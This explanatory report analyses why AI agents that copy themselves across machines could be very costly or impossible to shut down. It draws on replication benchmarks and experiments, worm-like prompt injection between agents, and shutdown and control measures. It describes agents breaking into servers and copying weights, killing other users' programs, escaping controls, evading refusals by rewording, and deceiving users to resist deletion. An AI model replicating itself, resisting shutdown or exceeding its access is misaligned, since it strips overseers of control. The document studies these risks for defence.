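# Why an AI agent that spreads across the internet could become very costly or impossible to shut down

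## What an AI agent is made of and how one is normally switched off

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, such as a web browser, an email account or a command line, which takes many steps towards a goal without a person directing each one. For example, an agent given a faulty program reads the code, edits it, runs the tests and tries again until they pass. Most agents run on one machine and one account, and whoever runs them can usually stop them in seconds. Since 2023 researchers have studied the case in which an agent sets up working copies of itself on other machines, which they call replication, and obtains the money or computing power to keep the copies running. No single company could then shut the agent down, and closing one account or data centre would not be enough. People who wanted to stop it would have to find and remove every copy. How hard that is depends on what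 the agent consists of and who controls each part.

### The parts of an agent

The trained model is a file of numbers called weights. Anyone who has the weights can run the model to produce output, a process called inference, which takes memory and computing power, usually on specialised chips called GPUs. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone can download and run these open-weight models. Others, including OpenAI and Anthropic, keep the weights of their strongest models on their own servers and sell access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's program send text to the model and get text back.

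A model's weights do nothing by themselves. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (Matsuoka, 2026) assigns inference and planning to the model and nearly everything else to the harness, the ordinary software around a model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. The harness also holds the credentials (passwords, API keys, payment details), runs the agent's loop of steps and saves its state between sessions. A fairly ordinary model can do a good deal of damage if its harness has too many permissions, but no model, whatever its training, can send data anywhere from a computer with no network connection.

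An agent's instructions and memory are often plain text. In OpenClaw, a free harness that people install on their own or rented computers, one file describes the agent's personality and values, another its working procedures, and others store what it has learned. The harness loads these files into the model's input at the start of each session. OpenClaw had more than 40,000 active installations in April 2026, according to *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026). The computer an agent runs on can also be ordinary. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* describes starting agents with a single command on rented virtual machines, which are portions of a cloud company's computers.

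Researchers differ slightly on what counts as a copy. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) requires the agent to reproduce its weights, application code and software environment on another machine without human supervision. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) lists weights, harness and prompt. It counts a copy as successful once the new model answers requests. It applies a stricter test to chains of copies, where the copy must launch an agent against the next machine. Neither definition requires the original's memory or credentials.

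| Part | Who normally controls it | Does a working copy need it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The developer; for an open-weight model, anyone who downloads them | Yes, or else access to a model running elsewhere |
| Harness | The agent's operator or a software company; some are free to download | Yes |
| Instructions and memory | The operator | Instructions, yes; without the memory a copy works but starts afresh |
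| Credentials | The operator and the services that issue them | Only for the services it uses, and it may obtain new ones |
| Machine | Its owner or a cloud company | Yes, with suitable GPUs if the copy runs its own model |

The parts differ greatly in size. The weights of the largest model that Air and colleagues had their agents copy took up about 119 gigabytes and needed two high-end GPUs to run, whereas an OpenClaw agent's identity fits on a few pages. An agent doesn't always have to copy the weights from the original machine. In some runs, the agent downloaded them unprompted from Hugging Face, a public site for sharing models.

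### How people stop an ordinary agent

The operator can end the process by pressing a stop button or shutting down the machine. A bank, email provider or code-hosting site can revoke the agent's account. The company that runs the model can refuse further requests, which leaves the harness without a model to plan its next step.

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the public documentation of 30 widely used agents and found a pause or stop control for 20 of them. Four agents that act autonomously had no documented way to stop them, and some business platforms only let users stop every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment. The researchers didn't test the agents, so some may have controls that the documentation doesn't mention. Even without a stop control, the operator can still switch off the machine or cancel the key.

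Nearly all 30 agents relied on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini models. Staufer and colleagues treat this as a weakness, because one outage or price rise would affect many products at once. It also makes the agents easier to shut down, since the three companies could together disable almost every agent on the list without knowing where any of them was running.

The same dependence has exposed some criminal software. Researchers at SentinelLABS, the research arm of the security company SentinelOne, looked for malicious programs that call a commercial model while they run. Such a program has to carry an API key, and the keys follow recognisable patterns. SentinelOne's *LABScon25 Replay* reports that a search through a year of files on VirusTotal, a service that collects suspicious files, found more than 7,000 samples with over 6,000 different keys. According to Security Affairs'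 *Researchers expose MalTerminal, an LLM-enabled malware pioneer*, most were harmless leaks. But some belonged to real malware, which stops working properly once the provider revokes the key.

Running out of money can stop an agent, just as losing a key can. The Automaton, an open-source agent template, pays for its own computing from a digital wallet. Its loop stops when the balance reaches zero, according to Bankless, a cryptocurrency publication. The Automaton's creator, who goes by Sigil, made this a design rule: "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." Such an agent has no owner whose card a bank could block, but it still depends on somebody continuing to pay it.

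All these methods work because someone controls a part that the agent cannot replace. They work less well when the agent has spares of that part, or when nobody knows who controls it. Both happened on a small scale in February 2026. In *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Scott Shambaugh (2026) describes how an OpenClaw agent wrote a public attack on him after he rejected its contribution to matplotlib, a widely used Python library. The anonymous operator had given the agent its own accounts on a virtual machine and switched between models from several providers, so no single company could see everything it was doing. The agent ran for six more days before the operator came forward. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote the attack without direction, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an agent.

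Any one of the model providers could have closed the agent's account, but the operator could then have moved to another provider. Because the agent had made no copies of itself, the operator or whoever owned the machine could still have shut it down at any moment with a single action. Shambaugh had no way of reaching either of them until the operator chose to write.

### Three things that can spread

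People who warn of spreading agents often have different objects in mind, and the answer to "who could stop it?" changes with the object.

A full copy of an agent includes its model's weights. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) describes an example built in an isolated test network. It is a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another without human action, and it uses an open-weight model to plan. Infected machines with GPUs run the model, and those without GPUs send requests to them. The worm uses no commercial service, so there is no access key to revoke. Cleaning one GPU machine would presumably cut off the weaker machines that relied on it, at least for a time, but the other GPU machines would keep running.

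The developer of an open-weight model can do little at this point. It cannot recall files that people have already downloaded, and Air and colleagues note that further training can remove a model's safety training. Stopping full copies is therefore up to whoever controls each machine or its connection, which may be the owner, the cloud company or the network operator. A closed model is harder to spread because the agent would first have to steal or recreate its weights and then find hardware large enough to run them.

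A copy can consist of only the harness and memory, and call a rented model. In *Personality self-replicators*, the pseudonymous writer eggsyntax (2026) argues that an agent like OpenClaw can replicate by copying only a few text files, which is far easier than smuggling out a frontier model's weights. Such a copy relies more on outside resources. eggsyntax expects the first of these agents to call the leading commercial models and later ones to run their own open models as these improve, which would make them full copies.

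While the agents still rent their model, its provider can cut off every copy that uses its service, wherever the copies are. eggsyntax nonetheless thinks such agents could be about as hard to shut down as computer viruses, though unlikely to threaten human survival. That judgement depends on whether the provider can tell the copies' requests from those of ordinary customers, and on how easily a copy that has lost its account can open another, perhaps elsewhere. The identity checks that banks, exchanges and cloud companies require directly affect how easily a copy can open a new account. The MalTerminal research is somewhat encouraging about detecting the copies, but the researchers were searching files that somebody had already uploaded, and an agent on a private virtual machine leaves no such file.

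The third object is a malicious instruction that passes between other people's agents. An existing agent reads a message, stores the instruction in its files, acts on it and sends it on, without anyone setting up a new agent. Zhang and colleagues tested this on unmodified OpenClaw software in a closed network, using five models. The attack succeeded in 63% of 2,250 trials, and the instruction travelled through as many as five agents in a row. It tended to weaken along the way, mostly because the models reworded it as they passed it on. Zha and Wang (2026), in *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, then designed instructions to survive summarising and paraphrasing, and passed one across three agents running on different harnesses, without access to the agents' weights or file systems.

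Every infected agent here has an owner who pays its bills and can switch it off, so this is in principle the easiest of the three to stop. But the owner has to notice the infection, and has to remove it as well as switch the agent off. Matsuoka points out that replacing the model leaves a malicious add-on in place, deleting the original email leaves whatever the agent has already written into its memory, and restoring a backup may bring the instruction back. Harness makers are better placed to help. OpenClaw's built-in isolation feature, which confines an agent's actions to a closed-off space, blocked the attack completely in Zhang and colleagues' tests. However, none of the deployments in the public configurations they examined had switched on the controls that would have broken the cycle.

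### Where the term "autonomous replication and adaptation" comes from

The idea of testing for this entered AI safety research through *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023), a report by ARC Evals, now called METR. The report examined whether agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to new challenges "in the wild", abilities it collectively called autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA. It was the group's first public report on its evaluations, and the announcement, *ARC Evals new report*, presented it as a pilot study.

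The researchers tested simple agents on 12 separate tasks that an agent would have to master along the way, rather than on the whole process, and the agents of that time completed only the easiest. Pan, Dai and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*, pick out the tasks that concern copying. These include writing a new agent that calls OpenAI's API and writing a script that starts the agent again whenever its virtual machine restarts. So from the beginning the term covered agents that use a company's model through an API as well as agents that run their own copy of the weights. Anthropic later adapted the concept and, according to Pan and colleagues, put more emphasis on offensive abilities such as exploiting software flaws and deceiving people.

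The 2023 scores are out of date, since later models have copied themselves from start to finish in laboratory tests. The list of abilities is less dated, but it covers only the agent, and whether people could still switch the agent off depends just as much on the defenders.

### The argument in six premises

Together, the first four premises below lead to the conclusion that a spreading agent would be very costly or impossible to shut down. The fifth concerns whether that situation will arise, and the sixth how bad it would be. Premises 3 and 4 need to be watched together, because a slow-growing population may still be hard to eliminate if some copies stay hidden, and even a fast-growing one may be easy to shut down if every copy calls the same commercial model.

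1. Agents can copy themselves. The copy has to run, and it has to be able to produce further copies.
2. They can obtain computing power or money. A full copy needs a machine that can run its model, whether stolen or rented, and a copy that calls a commercial model needs an account in good standing. An instruction passing between other people's agents needs neither, because their owners already pay.
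3. Copies can outpace removal. This depends on the doubling time, which is how long a population of copies takes to double, and on the removal rate, the share of running copies that defenders eliminate per day.
4. The available means of removal are incomplete or very damaging. Defenders may miss some copies, or may have to switch off machines and services that other people need. The shutdown cost is everything they spend or damage in order to stop all copies and keep them stopped.
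5. Some agents will begin to spread. Either a person releases one for the purpose, or an agent starts copying itself without anyone having intended it.
6. The resulting harm depends on their goals. Copies that carry on with a harmless task mainly use up computing power and money, while copies that steal or extort do damage for as long as they run.

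## What makes a spreading agent costly to shut down

Anyone trying to stop a population of copies has to find them, gain legal and technical access to the machines they run on, remove them, and keep them from coming back. Some of this work will also hurt people who had nothing to do with the agent. The shutdown cost is the sum of these five items:

shutdown cost = finding + access + removal + preventing return + damage to bystanders

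Most of the cost of shutting down a spreading agent can be measured in money and working hours, though a day without a hospital's patient records has no obvious price. Defenders can, to some extent, trade one cost for another. For example, if they can't identify the infected machines on a network, they may disconnect the whole network, which saves most of the searching but cuts off everyone else who uses it. The total therefore depends on the least costly combination of measures that works, and one very expensive measure need not make the total high if defenders can avoid it.

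Removing an agent from a machine is usually the quickest step, since anyone who controls the machine can end the process and delete its files in minutes. Preventing its return can take far longer. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) distinguishes containing an AI system, so that it can no longer operate freely, from neutralising it. He warns that defenders who lift their restrictions after containment alone are back where they started. Matsuoka points out that restoring a machine from a backup may fail entirely if the agent's credentials also let it alter the backups.

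### Four properties that raise the cost

*Can't we just unplug it?*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that more copies take more work to shut down because defenders have to locate each one and then act against it. A large number of copies also makes it likely that some will escape. Suppose defenders have a 99% chance of catching each copy, independently of the others. With 100 copies, they would have about a 37% chance of catching them all. With a million, they would miss around 10,000 on average, and to have an even chance of catching them all, they could miss no more than about one copy in 1.4 million.

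The number of copies matters much less when they all rely on something that defenders can take away. Full copies, such as those in Air and colleagues' tests, have no such shared dependency.

The difficulty of getting access to the machines depends mostly on how many people have a say over them. In one of Air and colleagues' tests, an agent and its three successors ended up on rented machines in Canada, the United States, Finland and India, belonging to three cloud companies. Removing all four without the researchers' help could have meant dealing with three companies under four legal systems. Governments may also refuse access. In *The Closing Window*, a paper on whether states could still restrain AI development, Barnett (2026) expects some governments to keep foreign inspectors out of their military data centres. Even an honest government would find it hard to prove to its rivals that it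 had no undeclared hardware. He adds that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted intrusive inspections of their nuclear sites despite deep distrust, so refusal isn't inevitable.

Hidden copies of an agent take a lot of work to find. A replicating agent leaves traces, such as large file transfers, unusual GPU use and network scans. But companies that work with AI move large models and start new model servers all the time, so some of these traces can look normal. Air and colleagues' copies also differed in their file locations, startup scripts and settings, so a search for one copy's exact pattern could miss another. The researchers cite a median of ten days for companies to detect an intrusion.

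Defenders facing hidden copies also don't know when they have removed every copy. Gruetzemacher describes a hypothetical agent that stores dormant copies on consumer devices and restarts them once the news suggests that restrictions are easing. A dormant copy would be very hard to find, but it would earn no money, do no damage and make no further copies until it was restarted.

The last property is entanglement with machines that people need. An operator can shut down a copy on a spare rented server at once, but may have to leave a copy running on the server that holds a hospital's records until a replacement is ready. *Can't we just unplug it?* notes that dependence makes a shutdown unattractive and also gives the people who would lose out a reason to oppose it. The essay predicts that emotional attachment to AI systems will produce perhaps as much of this opposition as economic dependence.

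Gruetzemacher grades responses to a spreading agent by the damage they do. The mildest disrupt at most one data centre. More severe ones restrict networks or computing across a wider area. The most severe shut down infrastructure such as electricity, which would probably affect billions of people through the loss of medical care, food and water. He expects the damage to increase suddenly, because an incident that spreads beyond one data centre is unlikely to involve only two or three.

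### Three meanings of "impossible"

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term loss of control for cases in which nobody controls an AI system any longer and getting it back under control would be "either extremely costly or impossible". The 2025 edition, as quoted in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025), used the vaguer phrase "no clear path to regaining control". The newer wording is better because it includes cost, but it doesn't define "impossible", which people use for at least three different situations.

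In the first case, nobody knows a method that would work. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, consider it unclear whether anyone could shut down an AI system that had spread widely across personal computers. This judgement reflects present knowledge and can change. Gruetzemacher argues that better security engineering, such as physical switches under human control at power stations, could make shutdown possible, though extremely costly, in some cases where it would otherwise be impossible.

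In other cases a method exists but would cause more disruption than people will accept. Cutting electricity to a region would stop every copy there without backup power, but no government would do that to stop an agent that sends spam. People will accept more disruption to stop an agent that attacks hospitals than one that quietly uses up computing time, so a fairly harmless agent could persist for years because nobody thinks removing it is worth the disruption.

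Finally, there may be an acceptable way to shut the agent down, but someone whose help is necessary may refuse to give it. That could be a government, a cloud company that doubts the evidence, or thousands of computer owners who ignore a warning. Such refusals can end, and Barnett rates states' refusal of international verification as reversible, but the release of autonomous AI models as almost impossible to reverse.

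People who call an agent unstoppable often don't specify which of these they mean. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of work combining cryptocurrency and AI, defines "unstoppable autonomous agents" as agents that "cannot be shut down". Taken literally, this definition excludes any agent that a single cloud company could delete under a court order, no matter how many copies of itself the agent had made.

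### Eradication and suppression

Defenders also have to decide how complete a shutdown they need, a choice public health has long faced with disease. *Towards the endgame and beyond* (Klepac, Metcalf and colleagues, 2013) distinguishes three goals. Control reduces a disease to a locally acceptable level and requires continued effort to keep it there. Elimination brings new infections to zero within a defined area. Eradication brings them permanently to zero worldwide. For a spreading agent, the counterparts would be keeping the number of copies tolerably low, clearing one country or one cloud company, and permanently removing every copy everywhere.

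By 2013, people had eradicated only two diseases, smallpox in humans and rinderpest in animals. The smallpox campaign cost about $300 million, not adjusted for inflation. The polio campaign cut cases by more than 99% after 1988, but by 2013 it had cost $9.5 billion and the disease was still endemic in three countries. Responding to outbreaks in African countries that had already eliminated polio cost $850 million between 2003 and 2009.

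The last cases cost the most because they tend to occur in the places that are hardest for health workers to reach, such as remote areas and war zones, or among people who refuse vaccination. Meanwhile, donors lose interest because the disease seems to be gone. Rinderpest returned after vaccination stopped too early, and it was officially declared eradicated almost a decade after the last detected case. Defenders looking for the last copies of an agent would probably face the same pressure to stop early, with even less certainty about how many were left.

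The comparison with vaccination has limits. A cloud company can delete thousands of copies of an agent with one command, while a vaccination team has to reach each person. But a vaccinated child usually stays protected, whereas a cleaned computer can be broken into again until its owner fixes the flaw. Anyone who has kept the agent's files can also start the population again.

Suppression is enough when harm rises roughly in line with the number of copies, as it would with agents that send spam or steal computing time, because halving the population then roughly halves the damage. It is not enough if a single surviving copy could do something catastrophic. Suppression also never ends, so eradication makes sense if its one-off cost is lower than the cost of suppression over all the years ahead, including the harm done by the remaining copies. That comparison has to allow for the chance that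 eradication fails, though an attempt that only achieves suppression may still be worth the money. The malaria eradication programme that began in 1955 failed, mainly because the parasites became resistant to drugs and the mosquitoes to insecticides, but Klepac and colleagues cite an estimate that malaria campaigns of that period, which cost more than $2 billion, produced benefits worth 17 times as much.

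### Four contrasting cases

The number of copies is a poor guide to the shutdown cost, as these four cases show.

| Case | Largest item in the cost | Can defenders stop every running copy? | Can they rule out a return? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A million copies at one cloud company | Telling the copies from customers' programs | Yes, if the company acts | Only if nobody has the files elsewhere |
| A hundred hidden copies on private hardware | Finding them | Perhaps, but they couldn't be sure they had | No |
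| A downloaded open-weight file that nobody is running | Preventing return | There are none to stop | No |
| An agent that depends on one rented model | Recognising its accounts | Yes, if the provider acts | Only while the agent has no substitute |

A million copies of an agent would probably be easy to stop if they all ran at one cloud company. The company owns the machines, knows which account is using each of them, and can suspend accounts in bulk. If each copy ran its own model on one high-end GPU, as the smaller models in Air and colleagues' tests did, the copies would occupy a million GPUs, which would be hard for the company to overlook. Barnett and colleagues also regard shutting down an AI system confined to data centres as technically fairly straightforward. Shutdown gets harder if the copies run inside real customers' accounts, because the company then has to separate them from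 legitimate work or suspend both.

The hundred copies on private hardware could easily cost more to shut down, even though there are ten thousand times fewer of them. The hardware may have a hundred different owners, some of whom put the copies there on purpose, and searching someone's home or office usually requires that person's consent or a court order. The defenders also don't know how many copies there are, so after finding 95 they couldn't tell whether five remained or five hundred.

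When a model's weights sit in an unused file, there is nothing to shut down, but there is also no known way to make sure that nobody ever runs them. Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem. The leading open models take up only about a terabyte, so a copy fits on an ordinary portable drive. He thinks authorities might be able to stop the spread of weights shared among a small group, but would find it extremely hard to confirm that nobody in the group had made another copy. Once thousands of people have downloaded a model, the realistic aim is to suppress it rather than eliminate every copy.

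An agent that relies on one rented model can be easy to stop even if it has plenty of money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes an agent whose expected revenue at least covers its running costs, including model use, servers, transaction fees and failed attempts. If the agent remains tied to one machine or to an account that requires an identity check, shutting down that machine or account can still disable it. Cutting off a shared model provider can likewise disable a thousand copies. If the provider can't pick out their requests, it could suspend the whole service, but most of the disruption would then fall on other customers. Once the agent can switch to another provider or to an open-weight model, cutting off one provider may no longer be enough to stop it.

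### How this differs from a model that resists shutdown

Much of the research on AI shutdown concerns a single model that evades or disobeys an order. In *The AI kill switch just got harder to find*, for example, Rogelberg (2026) reports on a study in which chatbots defied instructions and deceived users who asked them to delete another model. The study is evidence of how models respond to orders, but it does not measure how many machines somebody would have to visit if an order failed.

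A population of copies can be hard to stop even if none of them resists. Every copy might obey a stop command if it received one, but keep running because nobody knows where to send the command. A model that does resist can still be easy to stop if it runs in one place, because whoever controls the power supply can switch it off. Gruetzemacher calls the first case an "ARA swarm" and the second a "nuisance rogue". The swarm consists of fairly simple agents that spread over cloud servers and consumer devices and are together hard to eradicate. The nuisance rogue resists shutdown but lacks the abilities or access that would make it hard to contain.

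A model that resists shutdown by deceiving its operators may delay their decision to switch it off, and might use that time to set up copies elsewhere. Gruetzemacher describes a short period after a capable system escapes when it still depends on machines that people can identify. Stopping it during that period may take only a few actions, so even an hour's hesitation could make it much harder to stop.

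### Can someone always pull the plug?

How hard a spreading agent is to shut down depends on how many separate parties control the computers it runs on. The usual objection to the idea that shutting one down could be hard is that computers need electricity and people control the electricity. President Trump has made a version of this objection, saying that we "always have something to stop them". Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* replies that powerful AI systems run on many computers, so there is no single plug. But running on many computers isn't enough to prevent a shutdown, because one company can turn off all the many thousands of computers in a data centre.

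Every copy of the agent runs on a machine that somebody can switch off, but it does not follow that any one person can switch off all the copies.

Shutting down a spreading agent works when a few parties control something that every copy needs, such as a cloud service, a model or a payment account. They also have to know which machines or accounts to cut off, accept the damage to other users, and act before the copies find a replacement.

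Most agents working inside companies meet these conditions, and current emergency shutdown measures rely on them. Agent Kill Switch, a product from Salesforce's MuleSoft, blocks the credentials an agent needs and can halt anything from a single request to a whole company account. OpenAI tightened its procedures after its agents escaped their intended controls and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Staff must now pause the agent's activity when monitoring raises an alarm, unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm was false. OpenAI believes this monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. These measures are valuable mainly because they act early, while the agent still depends on the company's accounts and machines. They would do little to stop a copy already running an open-weight model on someone else's computer.

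A company has every reason to remove copies of an AI agent that have broken into its servers, because they take up computing power that paying customers could use. There is more reason to worry that a company would be reluctant to shut down its own flagship model, even when it could. *Can we just pull the plug?*, a page on the website If Anyone Builds It, argues that firms are reluctant to switch off data centres that bring in revenue. It adds that when companies saw AI systems planning to steal their own weights, they found reasons to dismiss each incident.

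## Copying itself to another machine

Shutting down many copies becomes a problem only if an agent can make working copies, which takes five steps. First, the agent has to reach a machine with a network connection, enough storage and, if the copy will run its own model, enough GPU memory. Second, it has to gain control of the machine by renting it, using a login that somebody supplied, or breaking in. Third, it transfers the weights, harness and instructions. Fourth, it starts inference by installing the software that runs the model, loading the weights onto the GPUs and checking that the model produces output. Fifth, the copy has to repeat these steps on another machine, or the agent won't spread far.

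An agent needs hacking skills to break into a computer, but only ordinary system administration skills to set up a model on a machine it already controls. Researchers have tested different combinations of the steps involved in self-copying, so the difference between a 70% success rate in one experiment and 6% in another may be due more to the tasks than to the agents.

### Testing the steps separately

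*RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) is a set of tests that the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, published in April 2025. Like the 2023 pilot study by ARC Evals, it tests parts of replication and not the whole process. Its 86 tasks fall into 20 families and cover four domains:

- obtaining resources, such as money and computing power
- exfiltrating weights, which means copying them out of the place where they are stored
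- replicating onto a new machine
- persisting on that machine for a long time

The researchers tested five leading models. The best, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored above 50% on 15 of the 20 task families, and on 9 of the 20 when they used only the hardest versions of the tasks. The score is the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds, so a model that succeeds in just 7% of its attempts would score about 52%. Such a lenient measure is reasonable if failures have no consequences for the agent, but on somebody else's network, each failed attempt gives the owner a chance to notice the agent.

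The models could rent machines from cloud companies, write programs that spread by themselves, and copy model weights out of systems with simple security. But they had trouble passing identity checks and setting up agents that would keep running reliably. Black and colleagues concluded that the models of the time posed no credible threat of self-replication, but that the ability could soon emerge if models improved in those areas or had human help.

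According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, the best model from early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on 11 of the 20 evaluations, but by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. The strongest models did best at obtaining money and computing power and worst at the later stages, copying themselves onto a machine and keeping access to it.

The 60% figure comes from simplified tasks that AISI tested one at a time. To replicate, a real agent would have to complete them in sequence without anyone noticing, so its success rate could be much lower. If a model managed each of four stages 60% of the time, and the stages were independent, it would complete all four only about 13% of the time. AISI judged that the models were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

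That series ends in summer 2025, and the models in it are now more than a year old. Other groups have since tested the process from start to finish.

### Copying onto a machine the agent can already use

In March 2025, Pan, Dai and colleagues at Fudan University tested self-replication from start to finish in *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention*. They asked agents to create a separate, running copy of themselves on a machine they could already access. The agent had to log in, transfer its code and weights, find and install any missing software, start the model, and then start the agent program. An attempt counted as successful if both the model and the agent program were running on the new machine and responding.

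The researchers tested 32 models, giving each ten attempts and resetting the environment between them. They chose mainly open-weight models, so that the copies wouldn't depend on a company's servers. Eleven models copied themselves at least once. The success rate rose from 10% for a model with 14 billion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights) to 70% for one with 123 billion. These rates are rough because ten attempts is a small sample, and seven successes are compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 40% and 90%.

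The agents usually began by examining their own files and working out how they were running. They then wrote a plan and revised it when a step failed. Some shut down other programs in the way, which the researchers hadn't expected. Shutting down programs on a machine that somebody else was using could do damage even if the copying failed.

These results seemed to contradict tests by Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which had reported between April 2024 and February 2025 that Gemini 1.0, o1 and o3-mini could complete only a few of the important subtasks of replication. Yet the models that succeeded at Fudan ranked well below o1 on public leaderboards. Pan and colleagues suggest that the harness may be one reason. Their harness made the model list what it had learned and what was still missing, and plan three steps ahead. The companies had published few details of their harnesses. The Fudan agents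 also had an easier start, since they didn't have to find, pay for or break into a machine.

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, an October 2026 review, rates the Fudan experiment as making autonomous replication "weakly plausible" and *RepliBench* as making it "weakly implausible". The two results are compatible, because an agent may be able to install itself on a machine it can already use and still fail an identity check when it tries to rent one. The review's more important criticism is that neither study showed an agent continuing to replicate while it had to obtain resources, avoid detection and add computing power.

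### Breaking in first

In May 2026, Air and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety group, published an experiment in which an AI agent had to break into another machine before it could copy anything there. They also tested whether a copy could make another copy. To their knowledge, nobody had shown either before with a model that transferred its own weights.

| Step | *RepliBench* | Pan and colleagues | Air and colleagues |
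|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a machine | Separate tasks on obtaining computing power | Researchers supplied the machine | Researchers supplied the machine and its address |
| Gain control | Partly, through renting | Agent logged in with access it already had | Agent broke in |
| Transfer the parts | Separate tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Start inference | Separate tasks | Yes | Yes |
| Copy repeats the process | No | Not shown | Yes, with the next target supplied |

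Most of the runs took place on a GPU server divided into two isolated environments, one for the agent and one for the target. The target ran a web application that the researchers had built with one deliberate security flaw. The agent received a single instruction, to take control of the target and set up a working model there. It then had to find the flaw and complete the task without human help. The team ran more than 1,000 experiments, with 22 versions of the instruction and four different flaws.

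The table gives the results for the first target. "Working copy" means that the newly installed model answered requests.

| Model doing the work | Runs | Refused | Took full control | Weights in place | Working copy | Success rate, excluding refusals | Success rate, all runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | 36 | 0 | 36 | 8 | 2 | 6% | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (Nov 2025) | 43 | 6 | 37 | 32 | 6 | 16% | 14% |
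| Claude Opus 4.6 (Feb 2026) | 40 | 4 | 35 | 35 | 29 | 81% | 72% |
| GPT-5 (Aug 2025) | 50 | 3 | 45 | 20 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.1 (Nov 2025) | 127 | 42 | 77 | 22 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (Mar 2026) | 82 | 46 | 34 | 29 | 12 | 33% | 15% |
| Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | 124 | 77 | 30 | 9 | 9 | 19% | 7% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 26 | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 31 | 0 | 25 | 4 | 4 | 13% | 13% |
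| Qwen3.6-27B | 59 | 11 | 28 | 27 | 16 | 33% | 27% |

The four Qwen models, made by the Chinese company Alibaba, are open-weight and copied themselves when they succeeded. The weights of the Claude and GPT models stay on their developers' servers, so the researchers put the files of Qwen3.5-122B-A10B on the agent's machine and had the agent install that model instead. The 81% for Opus 4.6 therefore measures how well it can break into an easy target and set up another company's model, not whether it could steal and run its own weights.

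Any copy that Opus 4.6 installed would be a Qwen agent, so the next attack would presumably succeed at a rate closer to Qwen's. Air and colleagues present the closed models' results as an estimate of what open-weight models will be able to do once they catch up. In December 2025, AISI cited outside estimates that open models were four to eight months behind. If that gap held, open models would have matched Opus 4.6 between about June and October 2026. Anthropic's tests of replication onto household devices roughly fit that estimate. Deccan Chronicle's *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) reports that GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed the whole process in a simplified setting with some security steps removed.

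### Where the attempts failed

Most failed attempts went wrong after the break-in. Opus 4 took full control of the target in all 36 of its runs but got the model weights onto it in only eight. Opus 4.6 broke in about as often, in 35 of 36 attempts, but then got the weights onto the target every time. GPT-5 took control in 45 of 47 attempts but never got a model to start.

The rise from 6% to 81% in nine months thus came entirely from the models getting better at copying files and setting up software. The Decoder's *AI agents can now hack computers and copy themselves* reports that the researchers link the rise to improvements in both hacking and coding. The models may have improved at both in general, but this test could hardly have detected better hacking, because the older models already broke into the target almost every time.

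The comparison between open and closed models isn't quite fair either. The closed models did the whole job as one agent, while the open models had to start a second agent to do the copying, so that no session would exceed the amount of text a model can handle at once. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B started this second agent in only half of the 30 runs in which it had taken control. Air and colleagues attribute most of the later failures to sessions that still grew too long or transfers that timed out. A better harness could fix some of these failures without a better model. The researchers used general-purpose harnesses and did no extra training, so a determined attacker could probably get higher success rates from the open models.

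GPT-5.4 and Qwen3.6-27B each succeeded in 12 of 36 attempts (33%), a sample small enough that each model's true rate could be between about 20% and 50%. But the jump from Opus 4 to Opus 4.6 is far too large to be chance.

### How much refusals matter

Air and colleagues left refusals out of their main success rates, which makes a large difference for some models. GPT-5.4 refused 46 of 82 times, so its success rate over all runs was 15% rather than 33%. Excluding refusals makes sense for measuring what a model can do, since a model that declines a task may well be able to complete it. The last column includes refusals, so it is the better guide to what an unmodified model would do if a criminal simply asked.

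Even that column may overstate how well refusals prevent copying. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B refused 62% of the time on the first target, never on the second and 78% of the time on the third, although the task was essentially the same. The researchers suspected that one target's name had triggered refusals. Rewording the request also avoided many refusals, and further training can stop an open-weight model from refusing. Occasional refusals would still be a nuisance to an attacker relying on a chain of copies, because a copy that refuses to continue makes no further copies.

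### From one copy to a chain

For an agent to spread, its copies have to be about as capable as the original. Air and colleagues tested this by saving the state of a machine where an agent had set up a copy, then starting that copy against a new target with a different flaw. Qwen3.5-122B-A10B succeeded in 19% of attempts from the first machine, 9% from the second and 6% from the third, again excluding refusals. The copies were still good at breaking in and mostly failed at the same later steps as the original.

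Because the researchers restarted each stage from a saved success, these rates don't measure how often a chain would get that far without help. If each copy had a single attempt, about one chain in a thousand would get through all three stages. But a real agent could try many machines, and even at a 6% success rate, the number of copies would grow if each could make a few dozen attempts before anyone removed it.

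In a separate variant, the agent also had to launch the next attack from the new copy. This worked in 2 of 32 runs for Qwen3.5-122B-A10B and 1 of 16 for Qwen3.6-35B-A3B.

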